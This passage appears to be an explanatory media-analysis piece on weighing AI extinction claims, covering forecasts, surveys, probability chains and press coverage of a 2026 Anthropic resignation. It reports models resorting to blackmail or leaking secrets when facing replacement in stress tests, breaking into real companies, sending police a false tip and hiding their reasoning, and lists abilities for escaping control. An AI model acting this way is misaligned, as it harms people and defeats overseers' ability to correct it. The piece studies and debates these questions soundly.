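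Most forecasters also expected that, by the end of 2026, AI would succeed four times out of five at tasks that take a skilled person three hours. AI reached that level in April. This measure comes from METR, and Davila Montenegro points out that its tasks are mostly about software. A model that can finish a three-hour programming task can't necessarily run a business unsupervised for three hours.

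Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and he had argued in 2025 that AI might match human abilities by 2030, so he had some interest in finding the sceptics wrong. But he was open about his own misses, and he reports that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth. Some people expected faster progress than occurred. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described a very rapid path to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, checked its numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace it described. They later raised this to about 75%.

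The forecasting record bears only on how capable AI will become, as measured by test scores, revenue and how much work people do with AI. A model's score in mathematics doesn't show what it would do if it could escape supervision, or whether anyone could stop it. Faster progress probably leaves less time to develop safeguards, but Todd did not measure how quickly safeguards were improving. An article that moves from "the experts underestimated AI" to "the experts may be underestimating extinction" makes unstated assumptions about how AI would behave, whether anyone could stop it and how quickly safeguards will improve.

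The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most developed objection to this premise. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) describe it in *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk. Thorstad argues that many predictions of superintelligence assume a long period of accelerating growth, even though transistors are becoming harder to shrink and each new research result takes more effort than the last. He expects any route to better AI to run into resource limits and the laws of physics.

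These limits are real, but they may not apply soon enough to matter. Thorstad argues against the idea that AI will one day surpass people by as much as people surpass mice, but an AI might be dangerous long before then. Davila Montenegro notes that physical limits also don't guarantee safety, because a harmful system could use existing data centres and better software can do more with the same machines.

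A narrower doubt is whether AI will improve as quickly at tasks that need judgement and long-term planning as it has at tasks with answers that are easy to check. Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks people give this doubt too much weight. In an interview summarised by Reed, he said superintelligence could arrive within two to three years but might also take 10 to 20.

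### Will it pursue aims that nobody intended?

The best-known evidence comes from stress tests, in which researchers put a system in difficult conditions to see how it fails. In June 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models in simulated companies. In some tests a model's goals conflicted with the company's, and in others the company planned to replace the model. According to Davila Montenegro, the models sometimes resorted to blackmail or disclosed confidential information. The experimenters had deliberately restricted the models' harmless options.

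The result still has value despite that restriction, just as a crash test is useful for learning what happens in a crash. But a crash test can't show how often cars crash. Suppose a model blackmails someone in 80 of 100 simulated runs. If the same rate held in real use and similar situations arose in one of every million tasks, the model would blackmail someone less than once per million tasks. If they arose in one of every thousand, it would do so 800 times per million. Anthropic's study did not measure how often such situations arise, so a headline such as "AI models blackmail users 80% of the time" would be wrong even if the rate in the tests were right.

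The break-ins of 2026 are stronger evidence in one respect, because the models attacked real companies. But Anthropic found no sign that Claude was pursuing any goal beyond completing its exercise. There is now good evidence that models will do things their makers did not intend in order to finish a task, but much less evidence that a model will form a lasting goal of its own and defend it against people. The extinction argument seems to need something closer to a lasting goal, although a sufficiently capable system that would not stop pursuing a badly worded task might be dangerous enough without one.

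*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest published survey of AI researchers, found a similar division of opinion. Respondents rated how likely it was that at least some of the best AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. About 82% thought it likely or very likely that some would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait the median respondent considered less likely than not.

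A common objection is that an AI can't want to kill anyone because it doesn't want anything. Gowers made this objection in January 2025 and now classes it as a bottom-layer argument. The standard reply is that a chess program has no desires in the human sense, yet it will block every attempt to trap its king. According to Davila Montenegro, the International AI Safety Report similarly defines the abilities relevant to losing control by what a system does.

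The objection does hold against warnings that depend on a machine becoming conscious. Bareis and colleagues found that a considerable share of the papers they reviewed defined dangerous AI by consciousness, self-awareness or sentience, usually without showing how a program would acquire them. A journalist who writes that an AI has "become aware" adds a claim that the argument doesn't need and that is harder to prove than the original premise.

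### Will the safeguards fail?

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, working to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. In a September 2026 post, he wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem, although he thought the company was making a sincere effort. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the post.

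Hubinger's statement is useful testimony because he was describing work he is responsible for. It shows that a leading lab lacked a plan in September 2026, but not that the lab will still lack one when it needs one. A reporter can also follow up on this statement more easily than on his estimate of the chance of extinction, for instance by asking Anthropic whether it agrees, what a plan would have to contain and whether it would build a superintelligence without one.

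Irving is slightly more hopeful. He thinks the big companies' methods are plausible and could work in combination, but he worries that all the evidence for them comes from models that are still worse than people in important respects. Developers correct today's models by noticing bad behaviour and training against it. If a model could reliably tell when it was being tested, they might miss bad behaviour that occurred only outside tests. According to the news site Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Irving says the newest models increasingly conceal their thoughts from people.

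Only 20% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to know an AI system's true reasons for a choice.

On the other hand, extinction would require safeguards to fail very thoroughly. In 2026 people repeatedly caught AI systems that had gone beyond their instructions and limited the damage. For example, they removed or rejected harmful code that models had uploaded, and Anthropic changed how it ran its tests. If small failures keep happening before large ones, developers can learn from the small ones.

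Informed people probably disagree most about this. Those who expect many small failures first will think ordinary engineering can cope, while those who expect a capable system to behave well until it can no longer be stopped will think people would learn the wrong lesson from the small failures. The record of 2026 doesn't settle the matter, because every system involved was weak enough for people to correct. Irving expects the most basic disagreements to last until it is too late to change course.

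### Would everyone die?

This premise has the least evidence and often gets the least attention. An AI that escaped human control could do enormous harm without killing everyone. A disaster that killed 99% of humanity would be far worse than any in recorded history, but it would leave about 80 million people alive.

Irving gives one of the more specific accounts. According to *Media Monitor*, he thinks an AI would need only four skills to kill everyone: hacking, to move between computers; persuasion, to get people to act for it; hiding its thoughts; and planning and coordination among many agents. He adds that companies deliberately train for very similar abilities.

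All four would help an AI gain power, but none is a means of killing. Someone who accepts the list still needs to explain how control of computers and influence over people would lead to the death of farmers who have never been online. The usual reply is that nobody can predict a much stronger opponent's moves, just as an amateur playing a grandmaster can predict the loss but not how it will happen. But the amateur can predict the loss because grandmasters have beaten amateurs many thousands of times, and nobody has a comparable record for conflicts between humanity and a superintelligence.

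An AI that killed everyone would lose the people who run power stations and make computer chips. It would need to replace them first, or not care about its own survival. Short versions of the extinction argument leave out this condition, though it doesn't make extinction impossible.

News reports often treat loss of control and extinction as the same thing. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This is a grave warning, but people might survive losing control. The headline presents his claim, which relies mainly on the first three premises, as a claim about extinction, which needs all four.

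### What the academic literature takes for granted

Bareis and colleagues looked for the unstated assumptions in writing on extinction. They searched two large databases of academic work in September 2024 and found 233 items. Removing duplicates and papers that mentioned the subject only briefly left 81, and at least two of the three reviewers read each one.

Almost none of the 81 papers discussed the conditions that AI development depends on, such as chips, investment, data centres and politics. Most described AI as an independent agent whose abilities kept growing. This implicitly assumes that money, electricity and political permission will remain available. People control much of this, so a forecast of extinction is partly a forecast of what governments and investors will do.

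The reviewers also criticised the many calculations of probabilities and dates. One paper concluded that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, and another proposed a maximum acceptable level of AI risk of 5%. Bareis and colleagues think such numbers have an "aura of perceived objectivity" and make the people who calculate them look like experts on the future.

They conclude that the scenarios are better described as "wishful worries" than as plausible futures that policymakers should prioritise. The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. An argument that leaves out a condition is incomplete, but it may still be possible to complete it. The reviewers also did their search before Anthropic's stress tests and the break-ins of 2026, and they excluded the preprints and company reports where much of the experimental work appears. They acknowledge that their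 databases don't contain every scientific view in the field. Their criticism is most useful as a list of questions, including who owns the machines, what they run on and who could turn them off.

### What 2,778 researchers said

In October 2023 Grace and colleagues invited everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 to take a survey, and offered them $50 for completing it. A journal published the study in 2025. Each respondent received only some of the questions, and the question about extinction had three versions. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but the cause or the time limit varied.

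| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median is the middle answer, with as many people above it as below. The mean is much higher because a minority of respondents gave very large figures. A reporter could accurately write that the typical researcher said 5%, that the average answer was 16%, or that between 41% and 51% of researchers, depending on how the question was worded, put the chance at 10% or more. These statements leave very different impressions, so a careful article would include at least two.

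None of the three questions was about extinction alone. A respondent who expected people to survive but lose all influence over their future should have counted that outcome too. The survey therefore can't support headlines about the chance that AI will "kill us all", although journalists often use it that way.

The answers are also hard to reconcile. Extinction caused by an inability to control AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI advances in general, because the first is one case of the second. Yet the median answer to the narrower question was twice as high. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

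Wording had an even larger effect on dates. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. In another study they describe, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by almost a factor of a million depending on how researchers asked. Numbers that depend so much on wording can show that many people are worried, but they don't measure the danger.

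Only 15% of the researchers invited took part. If all the others would have given a figure below 10%, the share giving 10% or more would fall from 41–51% to 6–8%. If they would all have given 10% or more, the share would exceed 90%. Neither extreme is likely. The invitations described the subject only vaguely, so worried researchers had little extra reason to reply. Grace and colleagues also checked for bias and found none large enough to change the results much.

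Estimates also depend on who is asked. The organisers of a public event at Harvard University asked their audience an adapted version of the question, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of between 40% and 60% before the event began. People who attend an event about existential risk are likely to be worried about it already. According to a listener's comment on the website of the podcast The Studies Show, the median superforecaster in a forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3.9%. The two groups' estimates hardly moved closer together after they read each other's reasons.

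Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress more than experts had. That would justify dismissing their 0.38% estimate if it was low because they expected AI to improve slowly, but it would be much less relevant if they thought killing everyone would be very difficult.

It also isn't obvious who the experts are. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey which found that many AI experts, though highly skilled at building systems, knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. It also cites the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, people who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher figures. They may have learned something that worried them, or studied the subject because they were already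 worried.

Opinion among researchers may have shifted since 2023, when about 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future and about 38% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions and samples differ, so the two surveys can't measure how large any shift was.

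### What a personal estimate means

In the same post in which he said Anthropic had no plan, Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone at ">10% within the next decade". In October, Irving (2026) gave a much higher figure in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*: "I believe there’s about a 50% chance we all die".

Each of these extinction estimates describes how strongly one person believes that extinction will happen. Hubinger puts the probability of extinction within ten years at at least 10%, which means he finds it at least as believable as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. He did not calculate this from how often civilisations have died out.

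A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain is also expressing a belief, but other people can test it by collecting all the days on which the forecaster said 10% and checking whether it rained on about a tenth of them. Nobody can do that for human extinction. If humanity is still here in 2036, that won't refute Hubinger's estimate, because he may well have thought survival much more likely than extinction.

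An estimate's bounds and time limit matter as much as its number. Hubinger's ">10%" is a minimum, consistent with a belief of 11% or 40%. It also covers only ten years, while two of the survey question's versions had no time limit. The headline of a column in The Irish Times, *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), used the same percentage with a much shorter deadline. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over the decade, only about four percentage points would fall before the end of 2030.

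Irving said that he was "not claiming precision". He chose 50% to convey that fundamental questions about AI remain unresolved. But uncertainty about a question doesn't make each answer equally likely. Not knowing whether a particular house will burn down this year is no reason to put the chance at 50%. Irving has other reasons for his figure, including the AI abilities he thinks would be enough to kill everyone, and those are a better basis for judging it.

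An estimate also depends on its starting point. In a comment on *AI Might Kill Everyone*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader started from the fact that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. That suggests a species has about a one in 100,000 chance of dying out in any ten years, and the reader guessed that the figure for humans was one in ten million. The essay's author started from arguments about AI and put the chance of doom at a few per cent. The fossil record is a good guide to the risk from asteroids and changes in climate, but not to the risk from AI, because no species in it built machines more capable than itself.

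Hubinger's job gives him a close view of how models behave and how well the safeguards work, but no special knowledge of pandemics, food supplies or how many people would survive a collapse, so his expertise covers only part of what he is estimating. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, complained that the press had hardly asked where such figures came from and had assumed that the people making the technology must know best. Davila Montenegro suggests asking what assumptions are behind the forecast and what the forecaster would have to observe to change it.

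A personal estimate also leaves room for people to change what happens. Irving says that what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, and he gives his figure of 50% as part of an argument for pausing AI development, not as a fixed property of the technology.

### Multiplying four guesses

Giving each premise its own probability and multiplying them makes an estimate easier to examine. Each probability after the first must be conditional, meaning it assumes the earlier premises are true. The figures below are invented.

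| Step | Middle guess | Each 0.1 higher | Each 0.1 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI far exceeds human ability | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| If so, it pursues unintended aims | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| If so, safeguards fail | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| If so, everyone dies | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Chance of extinction | about 5% | about 11% | about 2% |

The middle result is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.048. Hardly anyone could defend a guess of 0.5 against one of 0.4 or 0.6, yet lowering every guess by 0.1 gives about 0.017, and raising every guess by 0.1 gives 0.108, which is more than six times as high. Two people who roughly agree on every step could therefore publish estimates of 2% and 11%, and a reporter might present them as opponents.

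If each of the four steps has an even chance, their combined probability is only about 6%. To reach 50%, each step would need a probability of about 84%. Somebody with Irving's estimate must therefore be fairly confident of every step or think there are other routes to extinction.

Davila Montenegro warns that multiplying guesses can mislead when the uncertainties are linked. Suppose controlling advanced AI is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the chance of unintended aims is 0.1 and the chance that safeguards fail is also 0.1. If it is hard, the chances are 0.9 and 0.7. The averages are 0.5 and 0.4, as in the table, and multiplying them gives 0.20. But the two failures tend to occur together, when control is hard, so the chance of both is the average of 0.01 and 0.63, which is 0.32. The estimate for extinction rises from about 5% to nearly 8%. The calculation should have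 used 0.64, the chance that safeguards fail once an AI already has unintended aims, instead of 0.4, the overall chance that they fail.

A chain's estimate can also be too low because the chain describes only one route to extinction. People could use an obedient AI with no unintended aims to design a weapon that killed everyone. When the extinction statement appeared, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest dangers of a technology have usually come from the people who control it. They were not arguing for a higher estimate of extinction risk, but their point applies to any calculation that includes only the risk from an AI's own aims.

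The number of steps can also distort the result. Someone who wants a low probability can divide the story into many steps. Even at a probability of 0.9 each, ten steps produce 35%, and 30 produce about 4%. It is also possible to inflate the result by leaving out steps, such as governments failing to intervene.

Despite these faults, a chain is more informative than a single number because it shows where people disagree. If one guest says 2% and another says 30%, the presenter can ask each of them for the four figures. They may differ only on how likely safeguards are to fail, and discussing that would be far better than arguing over who is too gloomy.

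### From concrete to speculative

A typical governance concern differs from a typical extinction claim in whether the event has happened, whether outsiders can check it, and how many inferences it takes to get from the evidence to the conclusion.

| Claim | Has it happened? | Can outsiders check it? | Inferences needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Claude model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police | Yes | Yes, the police found it in their own records | Almost none |
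| Anthropic's August risk report understated how fast its research was accelerating | Yes, according to METR | Only with access to company data | One, that METR judged the data correctly |
| AI models may resort to blackmail at work | Only in simulations | They can run similar tests | One or two, from the simulation to real workplaces |
| People will permanently lose control of AI | No | They can check parts of the argument | Several |
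| AI will kill everyone by 2030 | No | They can check parts of the argument | All four premises, plus a date |

Claims fall along a scale, and the answers to the three questions don't always put a claim in the same place. The understated risk report concerns the past, but hardly anyone can check it. A prediction that an AI will reach a certain test score by next June concerns the future, but anyone will be able to check it in June. Claims also move along the scale. Before 2026, the idea that a model might break into a real company during a test was an inference from laboratory results, but such a break-in is now on record.

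"Speculative" describes how far a claim goes beyond the evidence, and a speculative claim can still be true. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress by AI in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd, but it came true within about 15 months. Many other speculative claims fail. The listener who commented on The Studies Show recalled the industry's promise that self-driving vehicles would by then have made truck drivers obsolete. An editor who calls extinction claims speculative is telling readers how much of the argument rests on inference, and should avoid a tone that implies the claims are silly.

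Much of what safety campaigners want doesn't depend on a risk of extinction. Someone who thinks that risk is zero can still want outside experts to test AI models, because models have already broken into companies and sent the police false information. The International AI Safety Report also documents fraud and sexual images made without consent. Davila Montenegro argues that independent evaluation and limits on what AI systems may do need not wait for a forecast of extinction to become certain. He adds that people should test whether these measures work instead of assuming they do.

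More drastic proposals need a larger danger to justify them. A pause in AI development, which Irving supports, would mean losing or delaying whatever medicines and discoveries AI would have produced in the meantime. A substantial chance of extinction or permanent loss of control might justify that loss, but false police tips could not. A reporter covering a proposed pause therefore has to examine the extinction estimates, while one covering a bill on outside testing can leave them out.

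## The September 2026 extinction warnings, from one post to the evening news

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X on the evening of Tuesday 8 September 2026. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, when it learns from huge amounts of text. Six days later, fear of an AI catastrophe was the top story on the ABC, NBC and CBS evening news.

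### What Coxon wrote

In his best-known sentence, Coxon wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over. Reporters can check whether developers believe this by asking them. Coxon also implied, but did not state, that the developers are right, a claim that depends on all four premises of the extinction argument. He offered no evidence for that claim. The thread contains no internal document, no test result and no incident that the public had not already heard about.

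Most of the thread was about the companies. Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but were racing to build superintelligence first because they believed nobody else would behave responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack", referring to the workplace chat program.

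He also proposed that American labs agree to slow down together, which he thought OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face had made more realistic. He said preventing a worldwide race might also take a temporary ban on making models more capable. He finished by asking other researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence without a rigorous understanding of its mind.

In his complaint about AI governance, Coxon named two companies but no dated act and no rule that either had broken. In an interview the next day for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He objected to private firms deciding for everyone while competing with each other. That objection may be sound even if nobody has done anything wrong yet. But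 Axios called him a "whistleblower" in its headline, which suggests that he had exposed some wrongdoing.

### How long he had worked at Anthropic

Coxon wrote that he had spent three years doing research at "both OpenAI and Anthropic", which some editors misread as three years at one lab. Fortune ran an Associated Press (AP) report, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), under a headline about what he saw "in 3 years of working at the lab".

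The best source is the Axios interview, in which Coxon said he had been at Anthropic for four months. He said he left two months too early for his shares to vest, or become his to keep, because employees must stay for six months. He joined OpenAI in 2023, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, so he spent most of the three years there.

He would not have seen much of Anthropic's safety work during four months in pretraining, but he could compare two leading labs from the inside, which few people can do. He also left before his shares vested, which makes it less likely that he was trying to raise Anthropic's value, although he still owned a stake in OpenAI.

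### From X to television

Gizmodo reported that Coxon had given The Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted the thread.

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied within hours that Coxon was correct. In the same post, he gave his estimate of more than 10% and admitted that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, added that developers believed AI could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly in the next few years, and that the most senior staff were the most worried. Fortune (2026) noted that Marks was speaking in a personal capacity. A third colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

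On Wednesday 9 September the story reached the wire services, the newspapers and the networks' websites. That day Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he wrote that he expected people to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without better alignment, and that "most people could die" if that happened. Someone created a Wikipedia article about Coxon. Interviews with WIRED, Time and CBS followed within days.

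By Sunday 13 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had responded, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". The software blogger paddo points out in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that Amodei also published a plan to keep building. On Monday the AP published an explainer, which PBS News carried as *What to know about recent dire AI predictions and calls for safeguards* (2026). It presented the warnings as the revival of a long-running debate. The three evening newscasts led with the subject that night. By Friday 18 September President Trump had dismissed the fears as a "hoax".

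The thread gained views fastest at the start. Axios reported more than 115 million views on 9 September. Forlini (2026), Fortune's senior AI reporter, gave more than 150 million on the afternoon of 10 September, and paddo gave 169 million on 13 September. About two-thirds of the 169 million views therefore came within roughly a day of the first post, so the thread had a large audience well before the evening newscasts led with the story. The AP wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, and one person can account for several.

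Earlier resignations had attracted far less attention. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's thread with Jan Leike's May 2024 announcement that he was leaving OpenAI, which had 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", drew about a million views. Unlike Coxon, both Leike and Sharma had worked on safety.

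Lichtenberg attributes the post's spread to Hubinger's support and a public that had already turned against data centres. Coxon told WIRED it was mostly timing, because AI models had recently broken out of their test environments. Lichtenberg also suggests an "availability cascade", a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for a process in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and their reactions spread it further. A true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one, so the 169 million views are not evidence that Coxon was right.

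### What reporters kept and what they lost

Several details of the original posts were easy to lose in a short news report: the word "could", the fact that the estimate was Hubinger's own, and Coxon's objection to private companies making this decision under competitive pressure. The table compares five reports, including Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), an article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*, which retells the Wall Street Journal interview.

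| Report | The warning | Hubinger's estimate | Coxon's complaint about the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Next Web (Stanciuc) | "Could kill all humans", in Hubinger's words | Described as personal | Kept, including the point about private companies deciding alone |
| AP | "Could threaten human life" | Left out | Competition kept, private companies deciding alone left out |
| Axios | Quoted exactly, under an opening line with a shorter deadline | Quoted, with "personally" | Competition kept |
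| The Philadelphia Inquirer | "Could kill us all" | Quoted, with "personally" | The companies were "pressing ahead" with models they might not control |
| Crowdfund Insider | "Could wipe out humanity before 2030" | The Journal's interview came before Hubinger's reply | The contrast between OpenAI and Anthropic kept |

All five kept the word "could". So did the headline of Welch (2026), *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, for the entertainment news site TheWrap. CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) used the word differently, to describe what an AI might become able to do, which is a weaker claim than that it might do it. The summary beneath that headline quoted Coxon comparing AI's development to "Terminator". Choosing that quotation was sensational, but CBS did not exaggerate what he had said.

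One sentence kept the word "could", but others expressed certainty. Coxon also wrote, "These will soon be superhuman systems that can hack anything", which the AP and The Philadelphia Inquirer both quoted. That is an unqualified prediction with no date more specific than "soon", and the AP printed no reply from anyone who doubted it. Reporters who checked only the most frightening sentence for overstatement would have missed this one.

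The coverage was less accurate about timeframes. Axios opened by saying three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI "could destroy humans this decade". Coxon had mentioned the end of the decade, but Hubinger's estimate covered the next ten years, to 2036, and Marks had said "the next few years". Axios printed all three statements in full just below, so a careful reader could correct the mistake. Paddo also gave Hubinger's figure as over 10% "this decade", and The Irish Times made a similar error in the headline described earlier.

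The AP changed Coxon's message most, softening his extinction claim and making his criticism of the companies harsher. Its reporter wrote that "some working on AI development" believed AI could threaten human life, which is milder than Coxon's "the people building AI" and "kill us all". The AP also reported him as saying that the companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. But he had described Anthropic as caught in a race whose dangers it understood, and he told Axios he had not seen it compromise safety for the sake of competition.

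The AP's most serious omission was Hubinger's response. The AP reported only that two current Anthropic employees had responded in agreement, without giving his name, his estimate or his statement that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence. That statement was the most useful new fact of the week, and news organisations that relied on the wire report would have missed it.

The Next Web kept the most detail. Stanciuc pointed out that Coxon had complained that neither company's safety work could withstand the pressure to compete, but had not called the work fake. However, she called Hubinger's post "unprompted", although he was replying to Coxon. Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'* clarified that Coxon was worried about future systems able to improve themselves, not about today's chatbots.

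Few of these reports pressed Coxon for evidence. Axios' editors were unusually frank in telling readers that the "vague warnings are impossible to validate or appraise", but published them because they thought members of Congress should know what AI's creators believed. Axios also got the most informative answer of the week when Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. Gizmodo's account of the WIRED interview mentions questions about why his posts had spread and what he would do next, which suit a profile but don't help readers judge the danger.

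### Three evening newscasts

The available comparison of the 14 September newscasts comes from NewsBusters, a website run by the conservative Media Research Center, whose stated mission is to "document and combat" falsehoods in the news media. Bonilla (2026) wrote in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* that ABC and NBC had echoed "hysterical fears of an AI Apocalypse". He judged that CBS was more nuanced and let viewers decide for themselves.

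Bonilla may be right about the difference in tone, but he was also arguing that the "Elitist Media" had launched a campaign for regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules written to suit itself. A critic who believes that will probably rate a newscast that calls for regulation below one that doesn't, however accurate each is. A fairer comparison would record how long each network spent on the story, whom it interviewed and whether its correspondent described what evidence there was.

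Experts disagree about whether AI will cause extinction, so a newscast can reasonably let viewers decide for themselves. But leaving open whether AI models had broken into real companies would be false balance, because the companies had already admitted it.

CBS was sometimes less restrained outside its evening newscast. On 9 September, CBS News had published *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (2026) on its website, and the "smart enough to kill us" headline followed.

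NewsBusters criticized CBS about two weeks after praising it. At the end of September, Houck (2026), in *We Are DOOMED*, accused ABC and CBS of a "melt down" over the lack of government regulation from a White House summit on AI. The networks' complaint was about governance, and whether the summit produced any regulation can be checked. Houck's headline presented that complaint as a prophecy of doom.

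### Critics on the left and right

Tim Graham, a longtime NewsBusters editor who writes a column for Fox News, criticized the same networks. In *BROADCAST BIAS*, Graham (2026) named Savannah Guthrie and Tom Llamas of NBC and David Muir of ABC as leaders of a panic that he likened to earlier panic about global warming. The comparison is weaker than it looks, since Brysse and colleagues found that climate scientists' official forecasts had more often been too cautious. The Maryland radio station WFMD republished the column on its website the next day (WFMD, *BROADCAST BIAS*, 2026).

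In France, the media criticism site Arrêt sur images called the coverage a journalistic failure. Prévost (2026), in *L'IA va tous nous tuer*, described a week of media panic that had delighted the industry. His summary presented a hacking story, Coxon's "apocalyptic prophecy" and the probabilities of extinction as parts of one panic. The hacking story at least deserved separate treatment, because reporters could investigate it.

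Bode was the harshest critic. He complained that reporters had built weeks of coverage on executives' baseless comments and the "vibes" of Coxon, who had been at Anthropic for four months. He added that the New York Times had presented Coxon's resignation to its listeners as a "rebellion" that would "change everything". Bode was right that Coxon had supplied no evidence and that four months is a short time.

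But he also attributed to Coxon the belief that software has already become sentient and escaped control. Nothing in the thread is about sentience, and it warns of systems that do not exist yet. Blaming the episode on one young man's vibes also gives too little weight to Hubinger, who was describing the state of his own department's work.

Bode also objected to an appearance on Fox News, where Coxon suggested that Trump could make a good deal with China and agreed with Trump that people had overplayed doomsday scenarios about global warming. Bode thought journalists should have asked how Coxon had voted, but Coxon's vote wouldn't affect the accuracy of his account of the labs. The climate remark did deserve a follow-up question, because Coxon had dismissed one group of worried scientists while asking the public to heed another.

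Writers who took the warning more seriously had complaints too. Forlini thought Coxon had failed to answer the most essential question, which was what the public should do. Coxon had proposed remedies, but they were for labs and governments, and the AP mentioned none of them. Linehan made a related complaint in The Irish Times, that coverage was short on answers. A reader who has heard only that insiders are frightened can't tell whom to believe.

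The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport was more surprised by the current employees who agreed with Coxon than by Coxon, because former employees had made similar claims before. His essay's title begins "Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people". The title wrongly calls a warning a threat, but it does convey how strange it was for a company's employees to give such a warning and keep working there.

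Bode and Bonilla disagree about most things, but both thought the coverage would help the industry get laws that protect it. Knowing whether the companies wanted such laws would not show whether the danger is real.

### The case for the coverage

When people warn the public about a product they are building, that is news even if they turn out to be wrong. If three engineers at an aircraft manufacturer said their colleagues believed the next model might kill everyone on board, no editor would wait for a crash before reporting it. Axios made a similar comparison, imagining Boeing's head of safety giving passengers odds of one in ten. But engineers can calculate the risk of a crash from tests and past flights, and Hubinger had no similar data for estimating the risk of extinction.

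Coxon's claim about what developers believe also held up. Hubinger, Marks and Benton confirmed it publicly, and Amodei said he mostly agreed with Coxon. They know what their colleagues think, so their statements are strong evidence that developers hold this belief. Their view on whether the belief is correct is an informed opinion. Three of them work in the same part of the same company, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between researchers who reached the same view separately.

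Axios had another reason to take the warnings seriously: its reporters had been talking for months with dozens of people inside the labs, who seemed increasingly worried and some of whom had seen models that the public had not. That is a good reason to investigate, but a weaker one for readers to be convinced, because they cannot examine the models or the conversations.

Gizmodo called the warning "not-at-all breaking news", and the heads of the leading labs had indeed signed a statement about extinction three years earlier. Hubinger's post added a probability, a date and an account of how prepared the labs were.

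### Was it alarmist?

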